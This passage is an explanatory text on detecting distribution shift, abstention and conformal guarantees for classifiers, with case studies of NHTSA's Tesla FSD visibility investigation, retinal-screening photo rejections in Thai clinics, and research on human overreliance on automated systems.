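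One of the distances is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

D = max over v of |F_train(v) − F_use(v)|

F(v) is the share of inputs whose feature value is at most v. Suppose the feature is a picture's contrast, and the classifier has labelled 100 recent pictures "tank".

| Contrast, v | Training pictures at or below v | Recent pictures at or below v | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
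| 40 | 25% | 70% | 45 points |
| 60 | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| 80 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

If no other value gives a larger gap, D is 0.45. With 2,000 training pictures and 100 recent ones, D would exceed about 0.14 by chance alone only 5% of the time, so the contrast has almost certainly changed.

A change the test flags may still be harmless. With 1,000 recent pictures instead of 100, the chance level drops to about 0.05, and the test would flag a slight haze that doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. A tester should set the alarm level by using labelled data from several known conditions to find the value of D at which accuracy falls below the requirement. The method can also miss harmful changes, because comparing one feature at a time doesn't detect changes in how the features combine. If fog makes the classifier call most trucks tanks, step 2 also puts those trucks in the wrong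 group.

The buffer also takes time to fill. At ten pictures a second, 100 pictures take ten seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time. This is fast enough to detect the onset of winter, but much too slow to detect a dust cloud across a motorway.

### Withholding single answers

A classifier can abstain on individual inputs when its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage (the share of inputs the classifier answers) and usually lowers the selective risk (the error rate among those answers). A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here are three points on such a curve for a hypothetical tank recogniser, with 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy pictures.

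| Confidence threshold | Answered in clear air | Of those, wrong | Answered in fog | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 (6.0%) | 1,000 | 250 (25.0%) |
| 0.7 | 900 | 27 (3.0%) | 800 | 136 (17.0%) |
| 0.9 | 750 | 9 (1.2%) | 600 | 66 (11.0%) |

Curves of accuracy against coverage differ a great deal between models. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance of 523 ImageNet Classifiers* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares such models. One vision transformer was 95% accurate on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about, and 99% accurate on the top 47%. A convolutional network in the same study couldn't reach either accuracy at any coverage. Someone who plans to use abstention should therefore compare the candidate models' curves, because overall accuracy can be a poor guide.

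### What the guarantees promise

A tester can use the tools for setting a fog limit to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. Suppose at most 3% of the answers may be wrong. The tester tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and stops at the first failure. At 0.9 the recogniser made 9 errors in 750 answers in clear air, so its error rate is at most about 2.1% at 95% confidence, and the threshold passes. At 0.7 the bound is about 4.1%, which fails, so the tester keeps the threshold at 0.9.

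Geifman and El-Yaniv used a related search in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). On ImageNet, their model answered almost 60% of the pictures, and they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that its five best guesses would omit the right class for at most 2% of the pictures it answered.

A program that uses conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of withholding an answer, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right class.

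1. Take 999 labelled pictures that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class, so that bad predictions get high scores.
3. Sort the scores and note the 900th lowest.
4. For a new picture, return every class whose own score would be no higher than that.

If the new picture comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions among the others. It has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 900, so the set contains the right class at least 90% of the time. This holds for any classifier, although a bad one returns larger sets.

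The 90% applies to all the sets together and may not hold for those with a single class. Suppose a tank-or-truck recogniser returns one class for 700 pictures and both classes for 300. The 300 sets with both classes can't be wrong, so all of the permitted 100 errors may fall among the 700, an error rate of 14%. A user who intends to act only on single-class sets should bound the error rate of those sets directly, as with the threshold above.

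### Why the guarantees lapse in fog

Both guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the test data. At the threshold of 0.9, the hypothetical recogniser's error rate rises from 1.2% in clear air to 11% in fog, far above the guaranteed limit of 3%. Coverage falls only from 75% to 60%, so an operator watching how often the recogniser answers would get little warning. In the conformal version, foggy pictures tend to have high scores, so a new foggy picture is no longer equally likely to take each position.

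The size of the problem depends on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using image, text and advertising data. As the data shifted further from the training data, every method's accuracy and confidence estimates both got worse. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data, worked well on such data but fell behind other methods as the shift increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best overall under shift, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

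Current models are better calibrated under changed conditions, but the problem remains. In *Where Are We With Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared calibration methods on eight image classification tasks with natural shifts. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks was still one of the most effective remedies. Newer methods designed for shifted data often brought no significant gain over simpler ones. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer may have to choose which conditions to favour.

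A threshold can still be useful when a classifier is poorly calibrated. In the table, the recogniser is overconfident in fog, but its wrong answers still tend to score lower than its right ones, so the threshold cuts the error rate from 25% to 11%. However, a threshold of 0.9 no longer reliably gives the expected error rate, and restoring that relationship between score and error rate requires labelled pictures taken in the fog.

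### Reweighting as a partial repair

When the new conditions are a different mixture of old ones, a tester can repair the guarantee by giving each test picture a weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that conformal sets keep their guarantee if each test picture's score is weighted by how common that kind of picture is in use relative to the test set, provided the weights are right and the correct answer for each picture hasn't changed. In the earlier example of a foggy coast, the share of foggy pictures rises from 10% to 60%, so each foggy test picture counts 0.6/0.1 = 6 times and each clear one counts 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44 times.

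Weighting the hypothetical recogniser's results to match the coast's proportions gives an error rate of 6.5% at the old threshold of 0.9. That is above the 3% limit, so the tester can look for a stricter threshold for the coast.

Weighting the test pictures reduces the effective size of the test set. With these weights, 900 clear and 100 foggy pictures give an estimate about as precise as 265 unweighted pictures would, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², because the result depends mostly on the 100 foggy ones. The weights are also rarely known. Developers can estimate them by training a second model to tell old pictures from new ones, but if that model is right almost every time, a few old pictures get enormous weights and the rest get nearly none. If smoke never appeared in the test, its P_old is zero and its weight can't be calculated.

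### Tesla's degradation monitor

A monitor's timing can matter as much as its accuracy, as a federal investigation of Tesla shows. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough.

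In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents, and the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

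When NHTSA closed the first stage, it wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned of more crashes from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency says these findings raise concerns, but it has not declared a defect.

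Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. Estimating how often the monitor fails would also require knowing how often cars using FSD drove into glare, fog or dust without crashing. Even the number of crashes is uncertain, because gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

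On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of what a tester would need to judge a monitor:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- how many fog, glare and dust examples the monitor's training and test sets contain;
- how often two versions of the monitor triggered correctly, triggered falsely, and failed to trigger;
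- the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages.

The agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model but not by weather, so even complete answers wouldn't be enough to calculate a crash rate per mile driven in fog.

The timings can decide whether an accurate monitor is any use. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, the monitor takes 1 second to recognise fog, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs

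30 × (1 + 2.5) + 30² / (2 × 6) = 105 + 75 = 180 metres

to stop. If the driver can see only 100 metres, a correct alert on entering the fog comes too late for a stationary car just beyond that distance. The car would have had to slow to about 20 metres per second (70 km/h) before it got there. A limit for such a system should therefore tie speed to visibility, and the monitor should act on the first signs of fog instead of waiting until the cameras have failed.

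Alerting drivers earlier also produces more false alerts. The agency asked what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the monitor miss more real cases. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A softer alert could be defensible, because drivers who hear a chime whenever the sun is low may well learn to ignore it. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, and only data on drivers' responses could show which effect is larger.

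Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes and on false detections. In October, a timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the engineering analysis as the latest step in the case.

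Tesla (2026) says in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that it routinely cooperates with regulators' requests and that, to its knowledge, no agency has concluded in any ongoing investigation that wrongdoing occurred. The statement covers all investigations of the company and doesn't address this one specifically. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports that, in other cases, the company has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times. This argument relies on the driver to take over when the system fails, but a driver can only do so in time if they know that the system can no longer handle the conditions. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in these crashes may not have known.

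Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also defended the choice of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that none existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. A second kind of sensor has a separate advantage for monitoring, even if he was right about ordinary radar as a way to steer a car. A system with only cameras has to use the same degraded images to detect both the car ahead and the degradation itself.

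The software keeps changing. Tesla began releasing version 15 to early-access customers on 21 November 2026. The release notes printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in faster driving profiles. Better speed handling could reduce the risk in fog, but less strict monitoring could increase it, so crashes and test results from earlier versions don't establish how safe the new version is in fog.

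### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A monitor can also do harm by being too strict. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand to study a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system did not grade photographs below a quality threshold, to avoid giving wrong results on poor pictures.

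In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Nurses were screening many patients quickly, often in rooms they couldn't darken to let the pupils open wide. Some of the rejected photographs were only slightly blurred, and one nurse told the researchers that she could read photographs the system rejected.

A refusal meant sending the patient to a specialist, perhaps at a distant hospital on another day, which could cost the patient a day's wages. If each patient had one photograph per eye, a 21% refusal rate means that between 21% and 42% of patients had at least one photograph refused. Nurses could retake a photograph, but that lengthened the queue and put the patient through another flash.

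The threshold may have worked as intended on every one of those pictures. The problems were the fallback, which burdened patients far more than the designers had allowed for, and a test set of better photographs than these clinics could take. Google's team later had specialists review refused photographs together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This made a refusal much less of a burden on the patient without making the monitor less strict.

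A later trial suggests that the system could work well when specialists support it. *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same photographs detected 84.8%. These figures don't show how many patients would have avoided a journey under a different quality threshold.

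Before deployment, a developer can estimate how often the monitor will reject pictures by running it on a few hundred taken by the people who will use the system, in the rooms where they work. If it rejects a fifth of them, improving the lighting may be better than lowering the threshold.

### Whether people keep to a stated limit

When no monitor enforces a limit, the user has to remember it and act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how well drivers do this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Researchers had told some drivers explicitly about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28%) still crashed while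 looking straight at the obstacle.

These drivers apparently expected the car to brake because it had dealt with everything else. Half an hour of good performance influenced them more than an instruction they had heard once. This is worrying for any limit that requires the operator to remain ready to take over. It also suggests that tracking a driver's gaze doesn't show whether the driver understands that the system is about to fail.

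Warnings added after a product goes on sale have a mixed record too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles because Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. The update made alerts more prominent and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, after finding crashes in vehicles that already had the update. Those crashes show that the update didn't end the problem, but without a comparison group we can't tell from them whether it helped.

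Short descriptions of how a model performs on particular kinds of input can help people decide when to rely on it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave such descriptions to 225 participants who were identifying fake reviews or classifying satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve the participants' joint accuracy with the model by helping them spot its failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

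How people learn about the limits also matters. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), participants looked for traffic lights in blurred street pictures with help from a model. A program first found groups of pictures on which people trusted the model too much or too little, and described each group in words. Some participants then practised on examples from these groups and got feedback. Others received only a recommendation with each picture on whether to trust the model.

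Practice raised accuracy by about 5% without slowing people down. The recommendations alone made participants slower and less accurate, even though they contained similar information. On a second task, answering multiple-choice questions, practice made no clear difference. People can probably learn a visible pattern, such as "it misses lights at night", more easily than they can follow case-by-case advice they don't understand.

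General training is a weaker protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to check its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it didn't stop doctors from following bad advice.

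Having a person and a model decide together isn't a dependable fallback either. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the model. A combination may therefore work well in fog that a person handles better than the classifier, provided the person knows they have the advantage there.

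For the drone unit, this evidence favours showing analysts foggy pictures that the recogniser got wrong, letting them practise on more, and repeating the exercise after each update. If exceeding the limit could kill someone, it is safer for the software to lock the recogniser when the instrument reads below 840 metres. The unit may still want an override for emergencies, such as a search for survivors. If so, the software should record each use, because the limit no longer works if people routinely override it in fog.
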